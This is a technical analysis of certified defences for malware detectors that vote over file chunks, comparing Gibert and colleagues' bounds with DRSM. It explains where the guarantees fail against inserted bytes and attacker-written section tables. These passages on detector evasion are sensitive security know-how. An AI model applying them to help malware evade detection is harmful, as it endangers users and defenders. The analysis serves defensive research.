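A file has at least four chunks if it is larger than 1,536 bytes at z = 512, or larger than 12,288 bytes at z = 4,096. These thresholds apply before headers and sections are padded. The guarantee for inserted bytes relies on that padding, which can add chunks.

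At the other end, no file can have a certificate against a patch that covers half of it. The margin cannot exceed N, the result of a unanimous vote, so a certificate requires N ≥ 2Δ. If p is at least L/2, then

2Δ = 2⌈p/z⌉ + 2 ≥ L/z + 2.

But N is L/z rounded up, which is always less than L/z + 1, so the required margin is greater than the number of votes. Certified accuracy at 50% of the file must therefore be zero, however good the base classifier is.

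A patch covering exactly half the file might touch only half of the chunks. A unanimous malicious vote would then become a tie, and the file would still be classified as malicious. The attacker can avoid the tie by starting the patch partway through a chunk, so that it touches one chunk more than half. In practice, though, overwriting a contiguous half of a working program would almost certainly break it.

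The limit applies to majority voting over chunks, not to every certificate. Lee also adapted PatchCleanser, an image defence whose network receives a large part of the input at a time. The resulting malware detector, PCM, can certify patch sizes that the improved voting detector, DRSM2, cannot.

### Certified accuracy with small chunks

Gibert and colleagues measured certified accuracy on the BODMAS files for patches of 1% to 50% of each file's length. The table below shows the results for voting MalConv with the smallest and largest chunks, and its last column is calculated from the theorem.

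| Patch size, share of file | Certified, z = 512 | Certified, z = 4,096 | Share of chunks that must vote correctly in a long file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 91.96% | about 51% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 89.77% | about 60% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 83.52% | about 70% |
| 30% | 80.46% | 71.59% | about 80% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 49.06% | about 90% |
| 45% | 40.26% | 25.34% | about 95% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | impossible |

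The last column restates the condition as the share of votes that must be correct. Since n_m + n_b = N, a malicious margin of at least 2Δ means n_m ≥ N/2 + Δ. If the patch covers a share q of the file, Δ is roughly qN plus one or two chunks, so about 1/2 + q of the votes must be correct, plus one or two more.

The certified accuracies thus show how the votes are distributed. At z = 512, the network labels at least 90% of the chunks correctly in more than 62% of the test files, and at least 95% of the chunks correctly in about 40% of the files. Certified accuracy falls sharply between 30% and 50% because few files come close to a unanimous vote.

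The spare votes explain much of the disadvantage of large chunks. A 100,000-byte file has 196 chunks at z = 512, and a 40% patch gives Δ = 80. Certifying a malicious verdict then requires 178 correct votes, or 91%. At z = 4,096, the same file has 25 chunks and Δ = 11, so 24 votes, or 96%, must be correct. The shortest files, such as the one in the three-chunk example, cannot be certified at any patch size.

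Gibert and colleagues conclude that certified accuracy falls as chunks get larger. For a 1% patch, this is true of AvastConv at every step but not of MalConv or MalConvGCT. MalConv's certified accuracy is higher at 2,048 bytes (93.88%) than at 1,024 (91.55%), and MalConvGCT's is highest at 1,024. Part of the reason is that accuracy on unaltered files also varies. The gap between MalConv's ordinary accuracy and its certified accuracy at 1% does widen with chunk size, measuring 0.7, 1.4, 1.8 and 4.3 percentage points as chunks grow from 512 to 4,096 bytes.

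For MalConvGCT at 4,096 bytes the loss is only 0.4 points, which is suspicious because the test files are the same, and those with too few chunks can't be certified under any network. The group's results for inserted content give this detector a certified accuracy of 95.10%, higher than its reported accuracy of 93.26% on unaltered files. That is impossible, because a file must be correctly classified to be certified. Either the numbers come from different training runs or one of them is wrong, and the ordinary accuracy seems more doubtful.

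### Certified accuracy of DRSM

DRSM's certified accuracies are much lower. For the smallest patches, where Δ = 2, Saha and colleagues report 12.2% for DRSM-4, 40.85% for DRSM-8 and 53.97% for DRSM-24. The table below gives the full results on test files. They chose different patch sizes for each detector, so the last two columns give the published figures that apply at 200 KB and 500 KB, identified with the formula for Δ.

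| Detector | Chunk size | Certified at Δ = 2 | Certified at 200 KB | Certified at 500 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM-4 | 512 KB | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| DRSM-8 | 256 KB | 40.85% | 40.85% | 18.85% |
| DRSM-12 | about 171 KB | 46.21% | 32.9% | 24.21% |
| DRSM-16 | 128 KB | 49.17% | 31.79% | 17.01% |
| DRSM-20 | about 102 KB | 52.68% | 47.13% | 21.81% |
| DRSM-24 | about 85 KB | 53.97% | 45.1% | 21.26% |

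The Δ = 2 column is a fair comparison of the detectors only for patches up to about 85 KB. Above that size, Δ rises to 3 for DRSM-24 but stays at 2 for DRSM-4 until the patch exceeds 512 KB. Having more chunks is a clear advantage against small patches but not against large ones. At 500 KB, DRSM-12 has the highest figure.

With four chunks and Δ = 2, DRSM-4 can certify a malicious verdict only if the vote is unanimous. It can't certify a benign verdict, because that would require a margin of five and there are only four votes. All of the 12.2% must therefore be malicious files. If half of the test files are malicious, about a quarter of the malware has a certificate and none of the benign software does. The other detectors can also certify only unanimous malicious verdicts at the largest patch sizes in the published table, where Δ equals half the number of chunks. Their certified accuracy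 at those sizes is between 1.85% and 4.25%.

DRSM-24 drops from 90.24% accuracy on unaltered files to 53.97% at the smallest patch size, while Gibert and colleagues' detector loses almost nothing. Short files are probably the main cause. If padding does not vote, as seems likely, a file needs more than 256 KB of content to have four voting chunks in DRSM-24, more than 768 KB in DRSM-8, and more than 1.5 MB in DRSM-4. If this explanation is right, the detector classifies many of the uncertified programs correctly but splits them into too few chunks to certify the result.

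Saha and colleagues also write that their detectors reach 37% to 64% certified accuracy when an attacker changes 200 KB, but the correct range from their table is 12.2% to 47.13%. No figure as high as 64% appears for any detector or patch size, even on the training files. The 2023 preprint and the conference version both give the incorrect 37% to 64% range.

They cite a graph for the range, and the error may come from the straight lines between its points. At 200 KB, a line from DRSM-4's accuracy without an attack, 98.18%, to its 12.2% at about 500 KB passes through 64%, and a line between DRSM-16's results at 120 KB and 240 KB passes through roughly 37.6%. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it reproduces both ends of the range. Certified accuracy instead drops in steps, each time the patch becomes long enough to reach another chunk, and DRSM-4's is already down to 12.2% for a one-byte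 patch.

### Percentages and kilobytes

DRSM's result for 200 KB (47% at best) is not comparable with Gibert and colleagues' result for patches of 10% (93%). Saha and colleagues describe 200 KB as 10% of a 2 MB file, but on most files the two attackers can overwrite very different numbers of bytes.

A budget set as a percentage grows with the file. A 10% patch is 1,024 bytes in a 10,240-byte program and about 102 KB in a 1 MB program. A fixed budget of 200 KB is 10% of DRSM's full input, two thirds of a 300 KB program, and more than the whole of a 100 KB program. Because of the 50% limit, no chunk-voting detector can certify a file shorter than 400 KB against a 200 KB patch. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of test files that are at least 400 KB long. All of Gibert and colleagues' files are at most 1 MB, so 200 KB would be nearly 20% of even the largest.

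Percentages, by contrast, can make short files look safer than they are. Attack payloads are often a few thousand bytes long regardless of the program's size. For a 10,000-byte patch at z = 512, Δ is 21 and a malicious verdict needs a margin of 42. Files with fewer than 42 chunks (up to about 21 KB) therefore cannot be certified against a patch of that size, although many of them count as certified at 10%.

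Converting either set of results into the other requires the length and vote margin of each test file, but the published tables contain only totals. Even with the same patch sizes, the results would come from two different collections of programs. A fair test would run both detectors on the same files and report the results by file length.

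## Where the patch bound is stricter than it needs to be

The patch theorem often requires a larger vote margin than a file needs to be safe. Simple arithmetic on the votes the detector has already counted can remove some of the excess. Removing the rest would require proofs about the network or the program itself, which are much harder.

### One chunk too many

The published count, Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1, is sometimes higher than any patch can reach. A patch touches the most chunks when it starts on the last byte of one. That chunk then holds one of its bytes, and the other p − 1 bytes extend into ⌈(p − 1)/z⌉ more chunks. The exact maximum is therefore

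Δ* = ⌈(p − 1)/z⌉ + 1.

The two formulas differ only if p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by z. At z = 512, a single byte can touch only one chunk, but the published formula allows for two. A 513-byte patch can touch at most two chunks, but the formula allows for three.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) had already given the exact count for images. Its formula is ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ for views r pixels wide and s pixels apart, which equals Δ* when r and s both equal z. Gibert and colleagues introduce their count for patches with p > 1, which excludes a single-byte patch but not patches of 513 or 1,025 bytes.

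For one contiguous patch, the correction raises the certified size by only one byte, from 1,536 to 1,537 for the 20-chunk file with a margin of 8. It matters more for scattered edits, where the exact count certifies the same file against four single-byte edits and the published sum against only two.

### Counting the votes a patch meets

The theorem also assumes that every chunk the patch touches was voting malicious. If some of them already vote benign, the attacker gains nothing by changing them. Suppose a patch starting at byte k touches m_k chunks with malicious votes. At worst, all of these votes switch and the margin M falls by 2m_k. A malicious verdict therefore withstands every patch of this size if

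M ≥ 2 × (the largest m_k over all positions k).

For a benign verdict, one counts the benign votes instead and requires one vote more, because of the tie rule.

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, proved a condition of this kind for BagCert, their image defence. They require the margin among the untouched votes to exceed the number of touched ones. If the patch also touches b_k benign votes, the equivalent for a malicious file is

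(n_m − m_k) − (n_b − b_k) ≥ m_k + b_k,

which simplifies to M ≥ 2m_k. Their inequality is strict, whereas a malware detector can allow equality because ties count as malicious. They also show that any input that passes Levine and Feizi's fixed-margin test passes this one too, but not the reverse. The published malware theorems use the fixed margin, so the application to files here is a new derivation.

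Take the file with 20 chunks, numbered from 0, and suppose that chunks 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 vote benign. The other 14 vote malicious, so the margin is 8. A 2,000-byte patch can touch five neighbouring chunks, and the theorem demands a margin of 10. But every run of five contains at least one benign vote:

| Chunks touched | Benign votes among them | Malicious votes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3 | 4 |
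| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 to 6 | 3, 6 | 3 |
| 3 to 7 | 3, 6 | 3 |
| 4 to 8 | 6 | 4 |

The remaining runs also contain three or four malicious votes. The attacker can therefore change at most four, which leaves a 10 to 10 tie, and the verdict is still malicious. The position test certifies the file against patches of up to 2,049 bytes. If the six benign votes were all at the end of the file, a patch could touch five chunks that voted malicious, and the test would fail with the same vote totals.

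The test requires no further evaluations of the network. A program counts the malicious votes in chunks 0 to 4, then moves along one chunk at a time, adding the vote that enters the run and subtracting the one that leaves. A 20-chunk file has 16 runs of five chunks. A 1 MB file has about 2,000, so the test adds only a few thousand additions and subtractions to the 2,048 network evaluations already done. The program doesn't need to check every starting byte, because any patch of this size fits within one of these runs.

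Files are easier to check than images because a contiguous run of bytes varies only in length, while an image patch varies in both size and shape. Metzen and Yatsura found that certified accuracy with Levine and Feizi's vertical bands falls almost to zero against patches 24 pixels wide and one pixel high.

If we assume the attacker controls every touched vote, no test can do better, because switching the m_k votes at any position where 2m_k exceeds M reverses the verdict.

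### How much the position test could gain

The gain is largest when the benign votes are spread evenly through the file. A patch covering a share q of a long file then affects about the same share of the malicious votes. If a share α of all chunks votes malicious, the verdict stays malicious when α(1 − q) is at least one half. The table compares this best case with the theorem.

| Patch size, share of file | Correct votes needed under the theorem | Correct votes needed with the position test, at best |
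|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 60% | about 56% |
| 20% | about 70% | about 63% |
| 30% | about 80% | about 71% |
| 40% | about 90% | about 83% |
| 45% | about 95% | about 91% |

The position test does not remove the limit at half the file. One patch over the first half and another over the second would together touch every chunk, so at least one of them touches chunks that cast half or more of the malicious votes. The required margin is then at least n_m, and only a unanimous vote has a margin that large. For a unanimous vote, the position test is no easier to satisfy than the theorem.

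The gains on real files are probably smaller than those in the table. Neighbouring chunks often hold similar content, such as parts of one large icon or one library, so benign votes are likely to cluster. If there is a run of Δ* neighbouring chunks that all vote malicious, the position test requires the same margin as the theorem with the exact count.

The position test never helps when a patch can touch only two chunks. It could help only if no two neighbouring chunks both voted malicious, but then malicious votes could outnumber benign ones by at most one, and even the easiest certificate needs a margin of two. The low figures that Saha and colleagues report for DRSM at Δ = 2 would therefore stay the same for any patch of two bytes or more.

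On images, Metzen and Yatsura measured a gain of about three percentage points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, against patches covering about 2% of the image, certified accuracy rose from 18.9% to 22.9%. These gains came from the same trained networks, with no loss of ordinary accuracy and no noticeable extra time. The gain on malware is unknown because the published tables give totals but not the order of the votes in each file. Anyone with the trained detectors and the test files could calculate it with little computation.

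### Removing the most one-sided run

Xiang and colleagues say Levine and Feizi's method gets relatively poor results because it ignores where the votes are located. PatchGuard uses their location in both the prediction and the proof. For each class, it finds the window with the most evidence for that class and removes it before comparing the totals. An attacker who concentrates evidence for the wrong class in one window therefore risks having that window removed.

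The method also works for chunk votes. In the 20-chunk file, suppose the detector finds the run of seven chunks with the most votes for each label and subtracts those votes from that label's count. Without an attack, this leaves 9 malicious votes and 3 benign. If a 3,073-byte patch turns all of chunks 0 to 6 benign, an ordinary majority vote would be 11 to 9 for benign. The modified detector subtracts those seven benign votes and five of the malicious votes, leaving four of each, and a tie gives a malicious verdict. Applying Xiang and colleagues' proof to every other run of seven chunks gives a tie or better, so this detector is certified for patches of up to 30% of the file.

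But this is a different detector, and it can give different verdicts on unaltered files. Suppose the chunks of a malicious file cast four benign votes, then eleven malicious, then five benign. An ordinary majority vote correctly flags the file, 11 to 9. If the detector instead compares the lowest count each class can have after losing any run of eight consecutive votes, malicious gets 3 and benign gets 4, so it misses the file.

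The measured gains over plain voting are modest. On CIFAR-10, with patches covering 2.4% of the image, the voting version of PatchGuard certifies 57.7% of images, compared with 56.2% for Levine and Feizi's method. Part of the difference may come from PatchGuard's use of confidence scores in place of votes. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers have called the masking guarantee "brittle", and that a suitable mask size is hard to choose in advance. Xiang and colleagues' own results make this seem less serious. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a mask sized for 4.5% patches still certified 86.0% of images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a mask of the right size.

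Zhou and colleagues remove slack that arises only when a classifier returns a shortlist. This could matter for identifying malware families, but it makes no difference when there are only two classes. Suppose 17 chunks vote 9, 4 and 4 for three families, and a patch controls three of the nine correct votes. The right family keeps six votes, and either rival could reach seven, so a test that compares families in pairs would allow for the right one falling to third place. But raising both rivals to six would take four votes and the attacker has only three, so the right family stays in the top two.

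Some newer image defences hide regions one at a time instead of voting on small pieces. The detector in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) raises an alert if the label or confidence of any masked copy fails its test. *MRCert* (2026), another masking method, cites the serious loss of accuracy on clean images that smoothing causes on datasets such as ImageNet. This loss is a weaker reason to abandon voting in malware detection, since MalConv loses less than one point with 512-byte chunks.

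### Chunks that are only partly overwritten

The proof assumes that a single changed byte can decide a chunk's vote. This probably overstates a patch's effect on the chunks at its two ends, where it may cover only a small part of the chunk. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked their own image network, the patch usually flipped scores in the middle of the affected region, but scores near the border were much harder to flip. Xiang and colleagues attribute a similar effect to stacked convolutions, which give most weight to the centre of each view. MalConv's single convolution doesn't weight the centre more heavily, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, but a patch still controls fewer bytes in the chunks at its ends.

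A 2,000-byte patch that touches five chunks fills the middle three, leaving 464 bytes for the two at the ends, so at least one end chunk has no more than 232 changed bytes. If one could prove that changing up to 232 bytes at either end of a chunk never switches the network's vote from malicious to benign, the patch could switch at most four votes. A margin of 8 would then be enough, even where five neighbouring chunks all vote malicious.

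Metzen and Yatsura suggest interval bound propagation for tighter bounds. It calculates, layer by layer, a range that each value in the network cannot leave, whatever the attacker writes. They used simpler bounds instead because those need no extra passes through the network. The first step would be easy for MalConv because its weighted sums add a separate contribution from each byte. A program can find the highest and lowest contribution of every overwritten byte, then add up the highest and the lowest separately.

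These ranges allow all 128 filters to reach their extremes at once, which may be impossible with actual bytes. With 232 free bytes, the final range would probably include both labels and prove nothing. The method is more likely to work when only a few bytes change. Large chunks don't solve this problem, because MalConv keeps only the highest value of each filter. One altered window of 500 bytes could supply many of those values, even in an 85 KB chunk of DRSM-24.

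### Bytes that have to stay intact

Gibert and colleagues point out that indiscriminate changes can stop a program from working, but they don't use this fact in their theorem. Suppose a defender had a complete list of the bytes an attacker can change while keeping the malware functional. Only chunks containing a listed byte could then change their votes. A malicious verdict would be certified if its margin were at least twice the number of malicious-voting chunks that contain a listed byte, no matter how many listed bytes the attacker changed or how scattered they were.

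In the 10,240-byte example file, the list might contain most of the MS-DOS part in chunk 0, unused space after the section table in chunk 1, and the slack space of the two sections in chunks 11 and 19. All four chunks vote malicious in the pattern above. Even if all four switched to benign, the vote would tie 10 to 10 and the file would still be classified as malicious.

The hard part is proving that the list is complete. A single working example shows that a byte is editable, but leaving a byte off the list requires proof that no other value works, either alone or in combination with other changes. The file format provides that proof for a few bytes, such as the two-letter signature at the start. In program code, however, an attacker can often replace one instruction sequence with another that does the same thing, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, which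 follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem. Running altered copies is not enough either, because a crash with one value does not rule out the other 254 possible replacements.

The attacker needs to preserve only the malware's harmful behaviour, so they can damage an icon, an error message or a feature that the malware never uses. If we assume that changing one byte can flip a chunk's vote, a defender can disregard a chunk only if the attacker can't change any byte in it without breaking the harmful behaviour.

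A patch that covers essential code can't be ruled out either, because it may keep most of the original byte values. In the 20-chunk file, a 2,050-byte patch can overlap five chunks voted malicious only if it runs from the last byte of chunk 0 to the first byte of chunk 5. That range includes half of the headers and the start of the code section, and overwriting all of it at random would almost certainly break the program. But under the theorem's assumption, the patch needs to change only one byte in each of the five malicious chunks.

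If the list includes bytes that attackers cannot edit, this only lowers certified accuracy, but omitting a byte they can edit may make a certificate false. A defender can avoid this risk by claiming only that no change confined to the slack space and the other listed gaps will alter the verdict. That certificate is valid whether or not other bytes are editable, but it does not cover an attacker who rewrites instructions.

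## Why inserted bytes break the vote and how padding repairs it

A patch certificate requires the chunks outside the patch to keep their bytes. Because the detector cuts files at fixed positions, this holds as long as existing bytes don't move, as in patch and append attacks. If someone adds 1,000 bytes to the end of a 10,000-byte file, its first 19 chunks of 512 bytes stay the same. The added bytes fill the 240 free bytes of the twentieth chunk and continue into two new ones. In DRSM, which always reads 2 MB, appended bytes replace padding zeros, so an append attack is equivalent to a patch attack.

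An injection attack does move bytes, and the proof then fails at its first step.

### How far an insertion disturbs the grid

Suppose an attacker inserts p bytes at position k. Each byte at position i ≥ k moves to position i + p, so its place within its z-byte chunk goes from i mod z to (i + p) mod z, where "mod" gives the remainder after division. This place stays the same only if p is a multiple of z. In that case, every chunk after the insertion moves p/z places later in the file with its content intact, and the only original chunk that can change is the one the insertion splits.

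For any other p, every later chunk gets different bytes, apart from coincidences such as long runs of zeros. The number of chunks in the new file that may differ is

⌈(L + p)/z⌉ − ⌊k/z⌋,

and if k is near the front, this is all of them. Leaving aside whether the program would still run, a single byte inserted at the start of a 1 MB file can change all 2,048 chunks at z = 512 and adds another. The published formula for patches allows for two.

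A shifted chunk may still cast the same vote. After a shift of 1,024 bytes, a 128 KB chunk of DRSM-16 keeps more than 99% of its content. But nearly any shift divides that content differently among MalConv's 500-byte windows, so the filter values can change throughout the chunk. The majority vote will often stay the same, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### DRSM and the extended header

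Saha and colleagues let the attacker modify or add bytes in one contiguous portion of the file. They write the altered file as x′ = x + δ and count the affected chunks by assuming that δ covers only p bytes. This holds when the attacker overwrites bytes, but after an insertion δ extends from the insertion point to the end of the file, even though the added bytes are contiguous. One could still apply the theorem by setting p to that whole length, but an insertion near the front would then count as a patch of almost the entire file, and no vote is large enough to certify that.

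One of Saha and colleagues' nine attacks, the DOS header extension described by Demetrio and colleagues, is of this kind. It lengthens the MS-DOS part of the file and fills the new space with bytes chosen to mislead the network. Saha and colleagues count it as fully inside their threat model because the new space is contiguous. They write only that the attacker increases the offset of the real header and modifies the file structure accordingly. This almost certainly moves the sections too, unless the new bytes fit into unused space before the first section.

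The attack was run on 200 malicious files that each detector had already recognised. It succeeded on 98% of them against undefended MalConv, 72% against DRSM-4, 78% against DRSM-8, 12.5% against DRSM-12 and 2% against DRSM-16. Appending bytes succeeded on at most 10% of files against any version of DRSM.

The high rates for DRSM-4 and DRSM-8 are consistent with a certificate that does not cover insertions. They don't prove that the attack defeated a certified file, because Saha and colleagues do not report which of the 200 files had certificates. For DRSM-4, the attack may have failed on every certified file. About a quarter of the malware has a certificate at the smallest patch size, which would be roughly 50 of the 200 files if the sample is typical, and the attack failed on 56.

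The totals for DRSM-8 are more suspicious. The attack failed on only 44 files, while certified accuracy at the smallest patch size is 40.85% of the whole test set. If the payload is shorter than one chunk and certificates are as common among malicious files as among benign ones, about 82 of the attacked files would have a certificate, and the attack would have succeeded on at least 38 of them. But the published figures do not separate the two classes. If half of the test files are malicious, the two results are compatible as long as at most 22% of the malware and about 60% of the benign programs have certificates. This is conceivable, since most of the benign programs came from download sites and may be much larger than the malware.

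Displacement may not be the main reason for the high rates. A file under 256 KB probably has only one voting chunk in DRSM-8, and the payload lies inside it. Overwriting the MS-DOS part without moving anything succeeded on 41.5% of the files against both DRSM-4 and DRSM-8.

The short-file explanation fits DRSM-16 less well, because a file under 128 KB should have only one voting chunk there too, yet the attack hardly ever worked. Perhaps few of the attacked files were that short, or perhaps all-zero padding chunks do vote after all and tend to vote malicious.

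### Padding each part to whole chunks

Gibert and colleagues restore the proof by adding a step before the cut. The detector reads the headers and the section table to find where the headers end and where each section begins and ends. It pads the end of each part with zeros until the part's length is a multiple of z, then joins the parts and cuts the result into chunks as before. Each part then starts at a chunk boundary, so a change in the length of one part can't shift the cuts in another. The zeros are added only to the detector's working copy of the program. Training uses the same step.

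Take a file with a 1,024-byte header, a 5,120-byte code section and a 1,536-byte data section, and let z = 2,048. The file is 7,680 bytes long and gives four chunks. An attacker inserts 512 bytes between the header and the code. Without padding, the chunks contain the following bytes, with code and data positions counted from the start of their own section:

| Chunk | Before the insertion | After the insertion |
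|---|---|---|
| 0 | header, code 0–1,023 | header, 512 new bytes, code 0–511 |
| 1 | code 1,024–3,071 | code 512–2,559 |
| 2 | code 3,072–5,119 | code 2,560–4,607 |
| 3 | data 0–1,535 | code 4,608–5,119, data 0–1,535 |

All four chunks change, although the attacker controls only 512 bytes. With padding, there are five chunks and only one changes:

| Chunk | Before the insertion | After the insertion |
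|---|---|---|
| 0 | header, 1,024 zeros | header, 512 new bytes, 512 zeros |
| 1 | code 0–2,047 | the same |
| 2 | code 2,048–4,095 | the same |
| 3 | code 4,096–5,119, 1,024 zeros | the same |
| 4 | data 0–1,535, 512 zeros | the same |

If the attacker inserts 1,536 bytes instead, the header part grows to 2,560 bytes and takes up two chunks. The code and data chunks each move back one place, but their contents stay the same. Gibert and colleagues use one network for all chunks, so a chunk gets the same label whatever its position.

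This would not be true of DRSM if, as it seems, it uses a separate network for each position, because a chunk that moved back by one place would go to a different network. DRSM's chunks are also too large for this kind of padding. In DRSM-4, where each chunk is 512 KB, a program with headers and five sections would take up at least 3 MB, but the detector reads only 2 MB.

Padding raises the number of chunks by at most the number of parts minus one, which can help short files. The 10,240-byte file from the earlier examples, with its 1,024-byte header and sections of 5,120 and 4,096 bytes, has three chunks at z = 4,096, too few for a certificate. After padding it has four, and a unanimous malicious vote is just enough to certify it against the smallest patch. But the header's chunk is then three-quarters zeros, and its vote counts as much as that of a chunk full of code. In a program with many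 short sections, much of the vote would come from chunks like this, which contain little evidence either way.

### Which insertions the proof covers

The proof holds if the attacker inserts the payload at the end of an existing section, between sections, in a new section or in the overlay. Gibert and colleagues do not list the space between the headers and the first section, but padding isolates a payload there in the same way, and they report certified accuracy for insertions there.

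The effect of 512 new bytes on the padded example depends on where they go:

| Position of the new bytes | Existing chunks that change | New chunks |
|---|---|---|
| After the header | header | 0 |
| End of the code section | header, last code chunk | 0 |
| New section | header | 1 |
| Overlay | none | 1 |
| Near the start of the code section | header, all three code chunks | 0 |

The header's chunk appears in most rows because the section table has to record new offsets or sizes. The proof omits these edits. If no entry in the section table refers to the bytes between two sections, the detector might attach them to the preceding section, treat them as a separate part or skip them. Gibert and colleagues do not specify which.

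The last row shows the insertion that the proof does not cover. Padding aligns the start of each section with the chunk grid, but bytes inserted in the middle of a section still shift the rest of that section relative to the grid. The shift stops at the end of the section, but a section can be most of the file. In a 1 MB section at z = 2,048, an insertion near the start can change all 512 chunks.

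Inserting bytes in the middle of code is difficult because instructions refer to one another by distance or address, and the attacker would have to correct these references. Inserting bytes into data that the malware never uses avoids this problem. Researchers are already studying attacks of this general kind, such as injection inside sections in *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024).

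### File alignment and 512-byte chunks

With 512-byte chunks, most Windows programs hardly need the padding. FileAlignment is normally a multiple of 512, so the offset and size on disk of each section with stored content are also multiples of 512. According to Microsoft's *IMAGE_OPTIONAL_HEADER32 structure (winnt.h)*, the recorded size of the headers follows the same rule. In a file that follows these rules, the headers and every section start and end at multiples of 512 bytes, so the preprocessing adds no zeros.

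An insertion can then move a section only by a whole number of chunks. If an attacker inserts 1,024 bytes after the header of the 10,240-byte file, the 18 chunks of its two sections move two places later in the file, but their contents stay the same.

In Gibert and colleagues' experiments, the chunk size z and FileAlignment are both powers of two, so padding makes a difference only if z is larger than FileAlignment. If section offsets were spread evenly over the multiples of 512, half of them would fall on chunk boundaries at z = 1,024, a quarter at 2,048 and an eighth at 4,096. In a file with an alignment of 4,096, sections start on chunk boundaries at all four chunk sizes. According to Microsoft's documentation, the *-filealign* compiler option accepts values from 512 to 8,192, and most developers do not need to set it.

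Programs whose SectionAlignment, the spacing of sections in memory, is smaller than a memory page (typically 4,096 bytes) are an exception. Microsoft's header reference requires FileAlignment to equal SectionAlignment in these files, which apparently allows values below 512. A section could then start partway through a chunk even at the smallest chunk size. The linker option described earlier also accepts any power of two, so the 512-byte minimum is not guaranteed.

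The same arithmetic weakens one of Gibert and colleagues' experiments as a test of padding. They inserted 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section, and tested detectors that vote over chunks of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 bytes. In eight of the nine combinations, the insertion is a whole number of chunks, so later chunks would have kept their contents without any padding. The exception is 1,024 bytes inserted against 2,048-byte chunks, where certified and adversarial accuracy were both 96.6%, slightly below the 97.0% on unaltered files. They report no run without padding, so it is unclear how much the padding contributed to this result.

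### Reading a table that the attacker wrote

To pad the sections, the detector must rely on the section table, which the attacker wrote. If Windows and the detector's parser (the code that reads the file's structure) interpret the table the same way, a false entry will usually stop the program from working. Where they interpret it differently, the attacker can mislead the detector without damaging the program.

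Nisi, Graziano and colleagues (2021) studied such differences systematically in *Lost in the Loader*. They worked out by hand which checks Windows XP, 7 and 10 perform when loading a program and wrote them as logical formulas. A solver then searched for files that one program would accept and another would reject or read differently. To test the formulas, they generated 172 unusual files that should run on one of the three versions, and all of them did. They also checked 2,543 real programs, and every file that the formulas marked as invalid for a version of Windows failed to run on it.

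The most important difference for chunk voting is in files whose SectionAlignment is smaller than a memory page. All three versions of Windows ignore the section table and copy such a file into memory unchanged, but the antivirus program ClamAV, the pattern-matching tool yara and the analysis tool radare2 still rely on the table. An attacker can therefore put false section boundaries in the table, and the program still runs.

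If an attacker alters a few header bytes to give false boundaries, a detector that pads according to them cuts the unchanged code in different places, which can change every later chunk. If the detector's parser keeps only the bytes that the table lists, code outside the listed ranges is left out of the vote. The attack requires positions in the file to match positions in memory, and many programs do not have this layout.

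Padding also weakens the guarantee against patches. On a fixed grid, the proof for patches needs no parser and covers the section table like any other part of the file. If the detector pads before cutting, a short patch in the table can move the boundaries and every later chunk. The theorem as written covers all altered files, including those that no longer run, so it is false for such patches even if the parser matches Windows exactly. A weaker version that covers only working programs might still hold, but it would need a proof that the parser reads every working program correctly. Gibert and colleagues neither name their parser nor discuss how it handles false or overlapping entries. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, still describes these certificates as deterministic, which is correct for the vote count once the boundaries are fixed.

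Nisi and colleagues found few such files in circulation. Only three of the 2,543 ordinary programs had any of the unusual header features they looked for, and all three contained resources but no code. Over 13 days in October 2020, they searched the files users uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and found 467 matches. The service was receiving about three million Windows programs a week, so the matches made up fewer than one in 10,000. Of the matches, 301 had a low SectionAlignment.

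Some malware authors seem to have targeted a particular parser. ClamAV expected at most 96 sections, and 77 of the files had more, often exactly 97. An attacker who knows how a padding detector works might therefore use these features even though they were rare in 2020.

Copying the behaviour of Windows is hard because the three versions also differ from one another. Nisi and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to read these files and recommend that tools let the user choose which version to imitate. The newest version they examined was Windows 10 version 1909, so details may have changed since.

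It may be easier for a detector to refuse a certificate to any file with a low SectionAlignment or inconsistent headers and send it for closer inspection. Judging by the sample of ordinary programs, this would affect few legitimate files. A detector with 512-byte chunks could also omit the padding. Its guarantee against patches would then hold without a parser, and a simple check of the alignment values and section offsets would show whether the sections lie on the grid.

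## Counting the votes that inserted content can change

When padding confines an insertion to its own part of the file, most existing chunks keep their votes. The proof must then bound how much the payload can still change the vote margin. An overwritten chunk can lower the margin by two, because its vote can switch from malicious to benign. A chunk made entirely of new bytes can lower it by at most one, because it had no vote before and at worst adds a benign one.

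### The published condition

In the 2024 extension of their workshop paper, Gibert and colleagues state that a malicious verdict survives any payload of p bytes if

n_m(x) ≥ n_b(x) + Δ, where Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1.

The condition for certifying a verdict is the same as for patches, but with Δ in place of 2Δ. A benign verdict needs one more vote because of the tie rule. The condition is derived for appended bytes and relies on padding to extend it to injections. If the attacker inserts several payloads, the total Δ is the sum of the values for each payload.

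Take the 10,240-byte file with 20 chunks of 512 bytes, 14 malicious votes and 6 benign. Its margin of 8 is just enough for a 1,500-byte patch. For an inserted payload of the same size, the theorem asks for a margin of only 4. The largest payload it allows is

p_max = z × (M − 1),

which comes to 3,584 bytes for this file, or 35% of its length, compared with 1,536 bytes for a patch.

### A vote missing from the proof

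The proof begins by observing that the payload can share at most one chunk with existing content, and that at most ⌈p/z⌉ more chunks hold new bytes. It concludes that neither vote count can change by more than Δ:

|n_c(x) − n_c(x′)| ≤ Δ for each class c.

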